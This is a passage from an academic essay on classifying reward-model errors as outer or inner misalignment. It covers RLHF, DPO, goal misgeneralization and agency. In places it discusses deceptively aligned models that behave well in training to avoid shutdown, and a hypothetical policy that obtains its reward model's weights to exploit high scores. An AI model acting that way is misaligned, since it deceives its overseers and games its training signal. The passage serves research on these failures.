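This argument works only if a reward function can be wrong even when the labels are correct. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much about the true reward function would remain unknown even with unlimited data. If we group together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, unlimited data can reveal the right group, but not which function in it is the true one. This is harmless if every function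 in the group leads to the same result when developers use it.

For comparisons of trajectories (an agent's whole sequence of states and actions), their theorem says that two things remain unknown if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. One is the reward for steps the agent can never reach. The other is "potential shaping", which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

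R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and Φ is any function of the state that has the same value in every starting state. Each later state's Φ is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so over a whole trajectory all the Φ terms cancel except the starting one. That term is the same for all trajectories, so their ranking and the best policy don't change.

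Perfectly consistent labelers would reveal less. If people prefer B to A 88% of the time, we learn how much better B is, but if they choose B every time, we learn only that it is better. The size of the difference can matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can take an outcome worth 1, or gamble on equal chances of 0 and 3. The gamble is better because it averages 1.5. A learned reward function that assigned the three outcomes values of 0, 1 and 1.5 would rank them correctly, but the gamble would average only 0.75, so the agent would refuse it.

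Casper and colleagues cite this research when they say that many reward functions can fit the feedback even with infinite data, but it supports the origin argument less than it seems to. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity of most data sources does no harm if the task is to compute an optimal policy and deploy it in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception. Their unlimited data also include every possible comparison, many times over. With such data, the labelers would have compared C with B, and the reward model would have learned that C is bad.

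The harmful ambiguity comes from comparisons that nobody made. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, and InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine answers to a prompt. Skalse and colleagues address this kind of gap when they say that if developers learn a reward in one environment and use it in another with very different reachable states, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. That remark supports the origin argument more than their theorems do. They also prove that much smaller changes in an environment can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained, but that result covers learning from demonstrations, not comparisons.

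Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, are more optimistic about what data can reveal. They assume that hidden factors generate the text, some reflecting intended preferences and others spurious. Under their assumptions, they prove that data can identify the factors that reflect intended preferences, even without a separate measure of the spurious ones. Real text may not satisfy those assumptions, but the result shows that what the data leave undetermined depends partly on what developers are willing to assume.

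### High accuracy and bad policies

The best experimental support for the origin argument comes from simulated robots. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers could use to label comparisons correctly and later check what the policy had learned.

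They first trained an expert policy on the true reward, then added random actions to get trajectories of varied quality. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 comparisons of other trajectories. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to infer the true reward. Finally, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps of reinforcement learning, and averaged the results over three runs.

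| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned score of each policy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the policy trained on the learned reward had a higher learned score than the successful policy in all three tasks. This rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning simply failed to optimize the learned reward, which would have produced a low learned score. In the terms of the regret decomposition, the shortfall was negative, as it was for the three-answer policy with β = 0.5.

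For example, in nearly all of the feeding robot's training trajectories, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, instead of a smaller distance. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but behind the head the signed difference becomes negative and the learned reward keeps rising. The policy therefore learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it.

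More accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies. In an experiment with noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5% that had trained on less data. Larger reward models did not necessarily help. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching policy but not the feeding policy. In the feeding task, the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which developers could hardly have removed because it is obviously relevant.

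Another of their experiments fits the origin argument less well. When the feeding reward model could not observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy with the same limited view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. The labels were correct here too, but the designers had chosen inputs that left out something the labels depended on. That seems more like a mistake in specifying the learning problem than a failure to generalize. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* similarly separates model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization.

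Tien and colleagues use "reward misidentification", rather than goal misgeneralization, for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behavior when a policy optimizes it. They argue that goal misgeneralization assumes the true reward is present throughout training, which was not the case for their policies. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes similar errors as causal confusion during reward learning, meaning reliance on spurious correlations in the training data. It adds that causal confusion can also make an agent pursue the wrong goal, and gives CoinRun as an example. The two papers describe largely the same mechanism, but this settles the label only if failures are already classified by mechanism.

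### Biased reward models for language

Showing that the labels were right is much harder with language models, because there is no true reward to compare them with. Reward models certainly have biases, and *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many are about as accurate as guessing on the hard items of the benchmark RM-Bench, which control for style. But a bias towards long answers could come either from how the reward model generalized or from the people who supplied the labels.

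*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides the most useful evidence for the origin argument. It scored every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt, and found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma had different value biases. It traced these to differences in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to words. It then trained new reward models on different base models, controlling the source and quantity of data, and the differences persisted. Labels alone cannot explain these differences, so part of the error comes from the base model. That part predates the reward model's training, so blaming how the reward model learned from its labels would be too simple.

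Other researchers edit biases inside the network. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activity correlated strongly with features such as length, and suppressed those signals. Editing fewer than 2% of the neurons made the reward models less sensitive to several kinds of spurious feature without making them worse in other ways. The bias signals were mostly in early layers. *BiasReducer* (2026) proposes to adjust a reward model's final scoring layer for each new dataset, again without retraining. We can learn from such edits where a network represents a bias, but not whether the bias came from misleading labels or an unlucky generalization.

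Labels may be misleading. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons for testing reward models, for superficial features that predict the preferred response, and found many. In the safety portion, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. Markdown headers were important in the factuality portion, and a teacherly opening counted for more than correctness in mathematics. *UNMASK* didn't test a reward model on these data. But if training comparisons have similar patterns, a reward model that relies on them is fitting its labels well, and at least some of the resulting error comes from the labels. A benchmark with these patterns would also be a poor way to detect the problem.

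### Would every prediction error be inner?

A spam filter might learn from correctly labeled mail that messages in capital letters are spam, and then block a genuine message written in capitals. Under the origin argument, this error counts as inner misalignment because the filter fitted correct labels and then failed on a new input. A great many ordinary errors in supervised learning also count by this standard, but hardly anyone uses the term so broadly.

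A defender of the argument could accept this consequence, but "inner misalignment" would then mean little more than poor generalization. Restricting the term to models with goals would exclude the spam filter, but it might also exclude the reward model, especially under the strict definition that requires a mesa-optimizer. A defender might instead say that a reward model's errors are special because a policy will be trained to exploit them. That is a sensible reason to worry more about them than about a spam filter's errors, but it appeals to the reward model's role, as the argument for "outer" does.

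Hubinger and colleagues noticed the resemblance between these failures, but they call the ambiguity of a mesa-optimizer's objective only "partially analogous" to the ambiguity in reward learning. The training data may fit many objectives in both cases, but a mesa-optimizer adds a further difficulty because training selects it by its behavior alone. In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. An agent whose objective is light and an agent whose objective is to press buttons will behave identically.

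The reward arrives with the light, so the data contain enough information to tell the two objectives apart, but training on behavior doesn't use it. A model trained to predict the reward at each moment would make an error if it predicted the reward when the agent pressed the button, and training could correct that error. So a policy can learn the wrong objective even when the data would rule it out for a reward predictor. Both failures begin with correct labels and end with a bad generalization, but this difference is a reason to doubt that they are the same.

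### Errors the policy never sampled

Both arguments become less clear if we ask whether the policy ever wrote the answer that the reward model scored wrongly. Training uses only answers sampled from the policy, so a wrong score for an answer the policy doesn't write never becomes a reward.

This can leave the trained policy far from the exact optimum. Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B about half the time each, and writes a bizarre answer D once in a million times. The reward model gives A a score of 0, B a score of 2 and D a score of 20. With β = 1, the exact optimal policy writes D 99% of the time. But if D stays that rare during training, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 sampled answers won't include it. The policy would then finish training without ever receiving a reward for D.

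Suppose this policy writes D after deployment, perhaps in response to an unusual prompt. The developers give D to the reward model and find the score of 20. If "the objective" means the reward model's scores for all possible answers, then the objective wrongly favors D, so the failure is outer. If it means the rewards the policy actually received, they were correct, and the policy has misgeneralized.

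One commenter in an online discussion of these labels prefers to classify a model's failures only by the rewards that were actually given. The discussion began with the worry that we may not know what reward would have been given in situations that never came up. The commenter replied that we often do know, because we can query the reward function, the reward model or the labelers, but argued that classifying failures by a reward that was never given makes no sense, since that reward had no causal influence on the final model.

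This argument is convincing as an account of what caused the behavior, but it fits less well with the 2019 definitions. Those compare a model's objective with the base objective in situations that training did not include, so they apply only if the base objective extends beyond the rewards given. An unsampled score also had no influence on the training that produced the policy, but it can influence behavior later. Developers may continue training with the same reward model, or the policy may obtain the reward model's weights and search for high scores, as in the thought experiment.

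In ordinary RLHF, many of the harmful errors are probably on answers that the policy did sample. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model is typically inaccurate outside its training distribution, which is where the policy will learn to go. Optimization moved Tien and colleagues' robots, for example, into states that were absent from the comparisons. Underrated answers are a little different, because a policy may try a good answer, get a low score and stop writing it. Casper and colleagues warn that if developers collect new comparisons from the policy's own answers, features with underestimated rewards will gradually disappear from the data, making the error difficult to correct.

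Fixing the boundary settles the dispute for an error that the policy sampled. If the system is the policy alone, its training rewards were wrong. The origin argument then does not apply, because it requires correct training data, and both sides should call the error "outer". If the system includes both models, the reward model is no longer part of the objective, so both sides can call the error "inner".

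Even if everyone agrees that the system is the policy alone, they can still disagree about whether answer D is an outer or an inner failure. Someone who sorts failures by role, and takes the objective to be the whole reward model, will call it outer because that objective favors D. Someone who sorts by origin will call it inner because every reward in training was correct. The choice depends on whether the label should describe the objective or what caused the policy's behavior.

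## Whether inner misalignment can occur in a model that is not an agent

A plain reward model only reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It never acts, and its output affects the world only through the policy that developers train on it. If we treat the reward model as the system, its wrong scores on unfamiliar answers look like an inner failure. Researchers define inner misalignment in at least four ways, though, and they differ on whether the term can apply to a model like this.

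### Definitions that require a search or a goal

Under the 2019 definition, a typical reward model probably cannot be inner misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's "purpose", which is what training optimizes it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimizes for. A reward model's purpose is to predict people's preferences. But like an image classifier, it probably doesn't run the internal search that having a goal requires, so it has no goal, or mesa-objective, that could be misaligned.

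A model that returns a single number can still run a search to compute it. Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as one example of a network that optimizes. TreeQN is a reinforcement learning agent whose network estimates the value of each available action by running a tree search over predicted future states. Its designers built the search in, but Hubinger and colleagues think a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar one. A reward model for mathematical proofs might learn to try out possible objections before scoring a proof, and the scores alone would not reveal that it was doing so.

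Hubinger kept the narrow definition in a later post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which reserves "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers. When a model's capabilities generalize but its objective doesn't, he calls this a failure of "objective robustness". That term could cover the reward model's error, but it fits awkwardly because the post defines objective robustness by an agent's behavioral objective. For a system that doesn't optimize, that objective may be as uninformative as the bottle cap's.

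*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a definition that doesn't require looking inside the network. It compares two explanations of a policy's behavior. On one, the policy is an agent pursuing some objective R. On the other, it is a "device", a fixed policy d that pursues nothing. Each explanation gives a trajectory τ a probability:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

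Here η is the weight given to each objective or device before observing any behavior. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns little reward in a new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position had a probability of more than 99.9% of being an agent. Another policy, which got stuck when its starting position changed, had a probability of about 7%.

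One could apply the test to a reward model by treating the text as the state and the score as the action, which makes every trajectory one step long. But if the model adds two points for every 100 words, an agent whose objective is to give such scores would produce the same outputs as a device that simply computes them, so only the prior weights η can distinguish the two. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly acknowledges that capabilities and goals are hard to separate in supervised learning, whereas in reinforcement learning capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to the reward function.

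Even so, the same paper attributes a "proxy objective" to the critic that helped the CoinRun agent learn. A critic is a network that only outputs numbers, which estimate how much reward lies ahead. This one gave much higher values near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. They concluded that the agent had learned to move right and the critic to "move to the wall". Since a critic can't move, its "objective" seems to mean what an agent would do if it followed the critic's estimates perfectly.

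Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* defines a policy's goals as its internal representations of features of outcomes, provided that these representations correlate strongly with its estimates of how valuable the outcomes are. A goal is final if the correlation stays strong after controlling for other features, and instrumental if it becomes much weaker. A policy is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences. Under this definition, a policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

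A reward model comes close to having goals in this sense. It outputs estimates of value, while Ngo says we don't know whether a language model like GPT-3 computes any internally. Shinoda and colleagues found that some neurons in reward models track length. If the score still depended strongly on such neurons after controlling for everything else, length would pass the test for a final goal, except that the reward model is not a policy. Ngo's definition concerns what a policy is trying to achieve, and a reward model's estimates never lead it to choose anything.

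A model that is not an agent can be part of a larger system that makes choices. Ngo and colleagues imagine a planning agent that rates its plans with a learned reward model, so a bias in that model is a bias in the agent's goal. Capabilities and goals are not always this easy to separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets and use an estimator to reject bad ones. Judging a target requires knowing whether and how the agent could reach it, so the estimator's errors can contribute to both capability and goal misgeneralization.

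### Goals without an agent

The broadest usage of "inner misalignment" requires neither an agent nor an internal goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* considers any function that learns from data. Under its definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, a model is capable of the intended task but its behavior fits some other goal and not the intended one. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. It treats goal misgeneralization as the same thing as inner misalignment. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, similarly describe it as a type of inner alignment failure.

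On this definition, ordinary classifiers can have the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, and interprets its goal as detecting rulers. Another classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. A reward model that scores answers by length is another example.

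The paper also gives an example with a learned reward. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices, and both times she picked a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant instead learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, which fit her choices equally well because disliking stops is enough to explain both. Alice then needs to choose between two non-stop flights, one by day at a cost of 4 and one by night at a cost of 8. Under her true weights, the day flight scores −4 and the night flight −11. Under the learned weights, they score 4 and 10, so the assistant books the expensive night flight.

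This assistant consists of a learned scorer and a line of code that picks the flight with the highest score. Together they search a list of options using an explicit objective, so they meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer, even though programmers wrote the search. Without that line of code, the scorer is just a reward model with three wrong weights. The broad usage doesn't require an agent, so both the full assistant and the scorer alone can have a misgeneralized goal. Under the stricter definitions, the scorer has no goal of its own, and its weights become a goal only when something uses them to choose an option.

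### What "competent but wrong" means for a scorer

Goal misgeneralization is supposed to be competent behavior directed at the wrong thing, but it isn't obvious what competence means for a network that takes no actions, or even for a policy. One commenter on *Outer vs inner misalignment* pointed out that "competent" can't mean earning high reward or behaving desirably, because a policy with a misgeneralized goal does neither. Another commenter suggested that competent behavior might earn high reward under some reward function that a person would find reasonable, or might include steps that are useful for almost any goal, such as not dying in a game.

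A reward model can't take such steps, but a version of the first meaning still applies to it. Its errors are competent if they follow a consistent alternative rule, and noise otherwise. In the three-answer example, the reward model gave 300 words of padding a score of 4, but that single score doesn't show whether it was following a rule. Length would be a good explanation if the model also gave 400 words of padding a 6 and 500 words an 8, but not if it gave them −1 and 3. *Goal Misgeneralization* would add the condition about tuning. Developers could train the model on a few comparisons that include padding and see whether it soon scores new padded answers correctly. If it does, it probably already had the ability.

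Length is the best-known candidate for such a rule. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines length bias as a preference for longer answers that comes from spurious correlations in the training data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), researchers have found reward models whose scores correlate with length independently of quality since RLHF was first used on language models. Longer answers are overrepresented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn the rule from this data.

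However, real reward models don't simply count words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation between length and reward of about 0.37 in one test, and 0.44 after a correction to the scores, whereas a model that ranked answers by length alone would have a correlation of 1. At 0.37, length accounts for about 14% of the variation in rank, and some of that may be legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that reduced the correlation but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. "Prefers long answers" is therefore only a rough description of what these models learned,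 and for some prompts it is the right preference.

The difference between a rule and noise may also matter less for a scorer than for an agent. An agent that breaks down usually does little harm, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do a lot. But an optimizer can exploit a scorer's noise as well as its rules. If 1,000 answers are equally bad and the reward model's errors on them are random with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. A consistent rule is probably still worse in RLHF, because a policy that learns to pad one answer can pad them all, but would have to discover each random error separately.

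### What the wider label leaves out

Hubinger has complained about the broad usage. In an online exchange, a critic described one of the difficulties as a problem with deep learning in general, and argued that a model not optimizing the reward function would perform worse in training. Hubinger replied that the critic understood inner alignment very differently from the paper that introduced the term, and that the argument fails for deceptively aligned models, which were the main concern.

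A deceptively aligned model pursues a goal that its developers don't want but behaves well in training for strategic reasons. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar model, which knows its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. This model behaves in training exactly as a model with the intended goal would, so developers can't tell from a good training record which of the two they have. A model must understand its situation and plan ahead to behave this way.

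A plain reward model that overrates padding scores each answer separately, and the score doesn't depend on later consequences for the model, so the error isn't deception. Anyone who suspects it can check by scoring a padded answer. Some proposed defenses against deception look for signs that a model internally represents its behavior as unwanted, but a reward model that has never seen a comparison with padding can make this error without any such representation. If people use "inner misalignment" for both failures, they may take a successful repair of a reward model as evidence about deceptive agents, which it mostly isn't.

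The broad usage has practical advantages, since some remedies apply to both scorers and agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* recommends more varied training data, and also suggests keeping several models that fit the data and asking a person when their outputs differ. But engineers could use both remedies just as well under the name "generalization failure", which has no connotations of scheming.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

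Some newer reward models do more than return a number. *Think Twice* (2025) sorts reward models into scalar models that output a score directly, generative models that write a critique first, and reasoning models that work through intermediate steps or a structured critique before giving a preference. The reward models in *Libra* (2025) write a judgment in prose and then rate each answer. Their developers train them partly with reinforcement learning, on judging tasks built from problems with verifiable answers.

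A reward model trained this way is itself a policy. Each word it writes is an action, and its own training rewards some judgments over others, so the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies without treating a score as an action. Suppose the reward model learned from mathematics problems whose correct solutions happened to be neatly laid out. If it then inspects the layout of every new solution, skilfully and at length, and passes wrong solutions that look neat, its goal has misgeneralized in much the same way as the CoinRun agent's. The reward model might also search for errors by writing down possible objections and testing each one. Whether this counts as an internal search depends on whether the written reasoning is inside the system boundary.

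Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to supply rewards for training another model. The judge had to score answers from 0 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and explain each score in a few sentences. Under its instructions, a helpful answer "anticipates follow-up needs". If the judge gives high scores to padding, the criteria may favor long answers, or the judge may have misapplied good criteria. Bad criteria would be a specification error. It is harder to call misapplying good criteria a misgeneralization from correct labels, because the judge did not learn this task from labels for it. The same network could be an agent in one program and a judge in another, and some training methods use one network as both judge and policy.

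A model used as a judge can make errors that have nothing to do with goals. Nait El Barj and Sautory asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare a simulated mouse's attempts to find cheese in a maze, using 1,800 pairs drawn from 158 attempts. GPT-4 preferred the attempt shown second in 56% of pairs and the one shown first in 43%, a slight bias toward the second. They dealt with this by showing every pair in both orders and averaging the answers, which didn't require a theory of what GPT-4 was trying to do.

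They then trained a separate reward model on GPT-4's preferences and used it to continue training the mouse, which had learned to head for the corner where the cheese usually was. They tried ten sizes for the region where cheese appeared in training. Performance in new mazes improved for seven of them and was about the same for the other three. GPT-4 could not solve the mazes itself, but its judgments helped correct another model's misgeneralized goal. The method did not depend on whether GPT-4 counted as an agent.

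### Values inherited from pretraining

Reward models also have stable preferences that resemble values, which may be the most tempting reason to treat them as agents. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found such preferences by having reward models score every token as an answer. The study covered 10 leading open-weight reward models and 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It used lists of words for two broad human values, which psychologists call agency (individual achievement, as in "success") and communion (relationships, as in "love"). This sense of "agency" is unrelated to whether the reward model is an agent.

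Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The Gemma models' ten top-scoring words included an average of five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma model scored "Love" highest and the Llama model scored "Freedom" highest.

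To test whether more human feedback would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. The gap was widest early in training, then narrowed and stopped changing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap. With Qwen as a third base model, 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with the other two. Another group's pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group's training method may preserve more of the base model.

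These results fit a consistent alternative rule, since the preference appears across many prompts and reverses as expected when the question asks for the worst thing ever. But it is hard to say that either reward model is wrong. Labelers who compare ordinary chatbot answers probably never indicate whether love is greater than freedom, and the designers may have no intended answer. Misgeneralization, even in the broad usage, requires something that the model should have learned instead. If there is a single intended ranking, at least one of the two models departs from it, but the comparison doesn't show which.

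Stable preferences don't make a reward model an agent either. A Gemma reward model gives "Love" a high score when someone enters it, but does nothing to bring love about. A policy trained on those scores might try to, and the researchers expect such policies to inherit the biases. However, their experiments measured only the reward models and the language models they were built on.

### Does being an agent depend on the boundary too?

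The argument so far has assumed that a plain reward model is not an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a claim is true or false only relative to a reference frame. The paper defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and uses four conditions drawn largely from earlier philosophical work: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts what it does in light of them. It argues that checking each condition requires a prior choice that the system itself does not settle. The reference frame is the set of these choices.

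Their example for the boundary is a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the environment. For the source of action, they cite earlier work on finding agents in causal models, where the answer depends on which variables the model contains. For goals, they point out that any system can be described as pursuing something. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, so some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. For adaptation, one can say that a fixed policy adapts because its actions change with its inputs, or that it doesn't because the same input always produces the same action.

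All four choices arise for a reward model. It adapts in the sense that its score changes with the text, but not in the sense that the function itself changes, since that is fixed after training. If the frame includes the periodic retraining that some developers do, it adapts in both senses. One can attribute the score to the reward model, or to the text and the labels. "Giving long answers high scores" could be a goal or just a description of a calculation.

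Abel and colleagues acknowledge that one might see the boundary as different in kind from the other conditions, because it determines which system we are asking about. In the flight example, the scorer and the line of code together choose flights, so they are a better candidate for an agent than the scorer alone. But this doesn't make the scorer an agent, any more than a car's ability to travel makes its engine a vehicle. Moving the boundary changes the question, so the answer for the reward model alone can vary only with the other three choices.

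Whether a model is an agent matters more for some definitions of inner misalignment than for others. It doesn't matter for the broad usage, which has no agency requirement. Ngo's definition and the agent-or-device test both need a standard for meaningful goals. The 2019 definition depends on whether a network searches internally. Researchers would still have to agree on which computations count as a search and where the network ends, even though internal search sounds like a plain fact about the network's structure.

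Some frames may, however, predict better than others, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge. They mention Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful, and suggest turning it into a rule for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. They leave open which rules are defensible, and say that their argument is philosophical and not yet a formal proof. Even if someone must choose a frame, it doesn't follow that every choice is equally good.

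For a plain reward model, the comparison is easy. In the padding example, "two points for every extra 100 words" completely predicts its scores. Calling it an agent that wants long answers either adds nothing or suggests behavior that doesn't happen, such as temporarily overrating short answers because that would lead to longer ones later. The agent-or-device test is one attempt to make such comparisons precise, and it gave clear results in the grid world. It still depends on prior weights for the possible objectives, and the researchers who used it admit that useful weights are hard to define. Different weights could change a close result, but the test would classify a network that adds points for length as an agent only if the weights were rather strange.

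Judges that reason are a less clear case. If a judge always follows the same checklist, the checklist predicts its verdicts without any mention of goals. But suppose developers block its usual way of checking a fact, and it finds another way and reaches the same verdict. If it does this for many kinds of obstacle, describing what it is trying to establish will predict its next step better than any list of its past steps. "Inner misalignment" could then mean much the same for the judge as for a policy.

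## Training methods that move or remove the boundary

Developers can merge the reward model with the policy, ship it as part of the product, or replace it with a program, all without collecting new human comparisons. A wrong generalization from the same comparisons then ends up in a different component and often gets a different label.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The exact solution to the RLHF problem gives the best policy for a reward, and DPO uses the same formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy is the best one:

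r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the last term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

It is positive for answers that the policy writes more often than the reference model does, and negative for answers that it writes less often. Putting it into the usual reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

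L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

The loss and the comparisons are the same, but gradient descent now adjusts the policy itself. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. The preferred answer can still become less likely than before if the probability of the other answer falls by a larger factor.

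In the three-answer example, labelers compared only A with B and preferred B 88% of the time. With β = 1, the DPO loss is as low as possible for any policy that writes B about 7.4 times as often as A. It doesn't depend on how often the policy writes C, so these three policies have exactly the same loss:

| How the policy treats C | A | B | C | Implicit reward of C (A = 0, B = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
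| Correctly | 11.9% | 87.7% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Leaves its probability unchanged | 11.7% | 86.3% | 2.0% | 1.43 |
| By the length rule | 9.4% | 69.6% | 21.0% | 4 |

RLHF with β = 1 produces the last policy when the reward model has learned to score by length. Under RLHF, someone who treated the policy as the system could call its padding an outer failure, because the reward model gave C a score of 4. Under DPO, the policy learns directly from the human comparisons, which were correct. The wrong generalization is in the policy, so the failure is inner in the looser usage, even with the boundary drawn around the policy alone.

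Attributing the policy's behavior to a flawed implicit reward doesn't justify keeping the label "outer." *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that this reward exists only after training, so it can't be the objective that selected the policy. The paper also proves that every policy is the KL-regularized optimum of its own implicit reward, so failing to optimize that reward can't be what makes a policy misaligned.

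*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that DPO does not eliminate reward modeling entirely, because the policy's log-ratio still acts as a reward model. That seems right, though DPO does remove the separate component that one could place outside the policy. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) counts this as an advantage, since the implicit reward "remains inherently aligned with the policy throughout optimization". However, the implicit reward can match the policy without matching what people want. In the last row of the table, the policy and its implicit reward match perfectly on padding.

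### Real networks and the limits of the equivalence

DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under ideal conditions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods have the same solution, for any number of comparisons, if the available reward models are exactly those that the available policies can express, those policies include the ideal one, and training finds the exact optimum. They observe that a reward model can't add information to the comparisons it learned from, which makes it puzzling that RLHF often works better than DPO.

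Swamy and colleagues looked for the cause by training Pythia language models to write summaries, using the same starting checkpoint, preference data and optimizer throughout. In one experiment, they took a finished DPO policy and sampled 25 summaries for each prompt. A separate reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the policy, ranked the summaries, and they ran DPO again on the best and worst of each batch. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries to be better, even though the second round used no new human labels. The reward model had apparently learned something from the comparisons that the policy had not. Swamy and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so training finds a good reward model more easily than a good policy.

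*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) focuses on a different problem, which is that a language model can't represent every reward function because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers. DPO finds the closest one the model can represent, and which one is closest depends on which pairs the developers compared most often.

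They give an example with a best, a fair and a bad answer, whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and writes these answers with probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the fair and the bad answer, DPO raises θ to favor the fair one, which also makes the best answer less likely. At θ = 0.5, the mean true score has fallen from 1 to 0.88. This failure occurs even with unlimited comparisons drawn from the correct preferences. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ and improved the policy.

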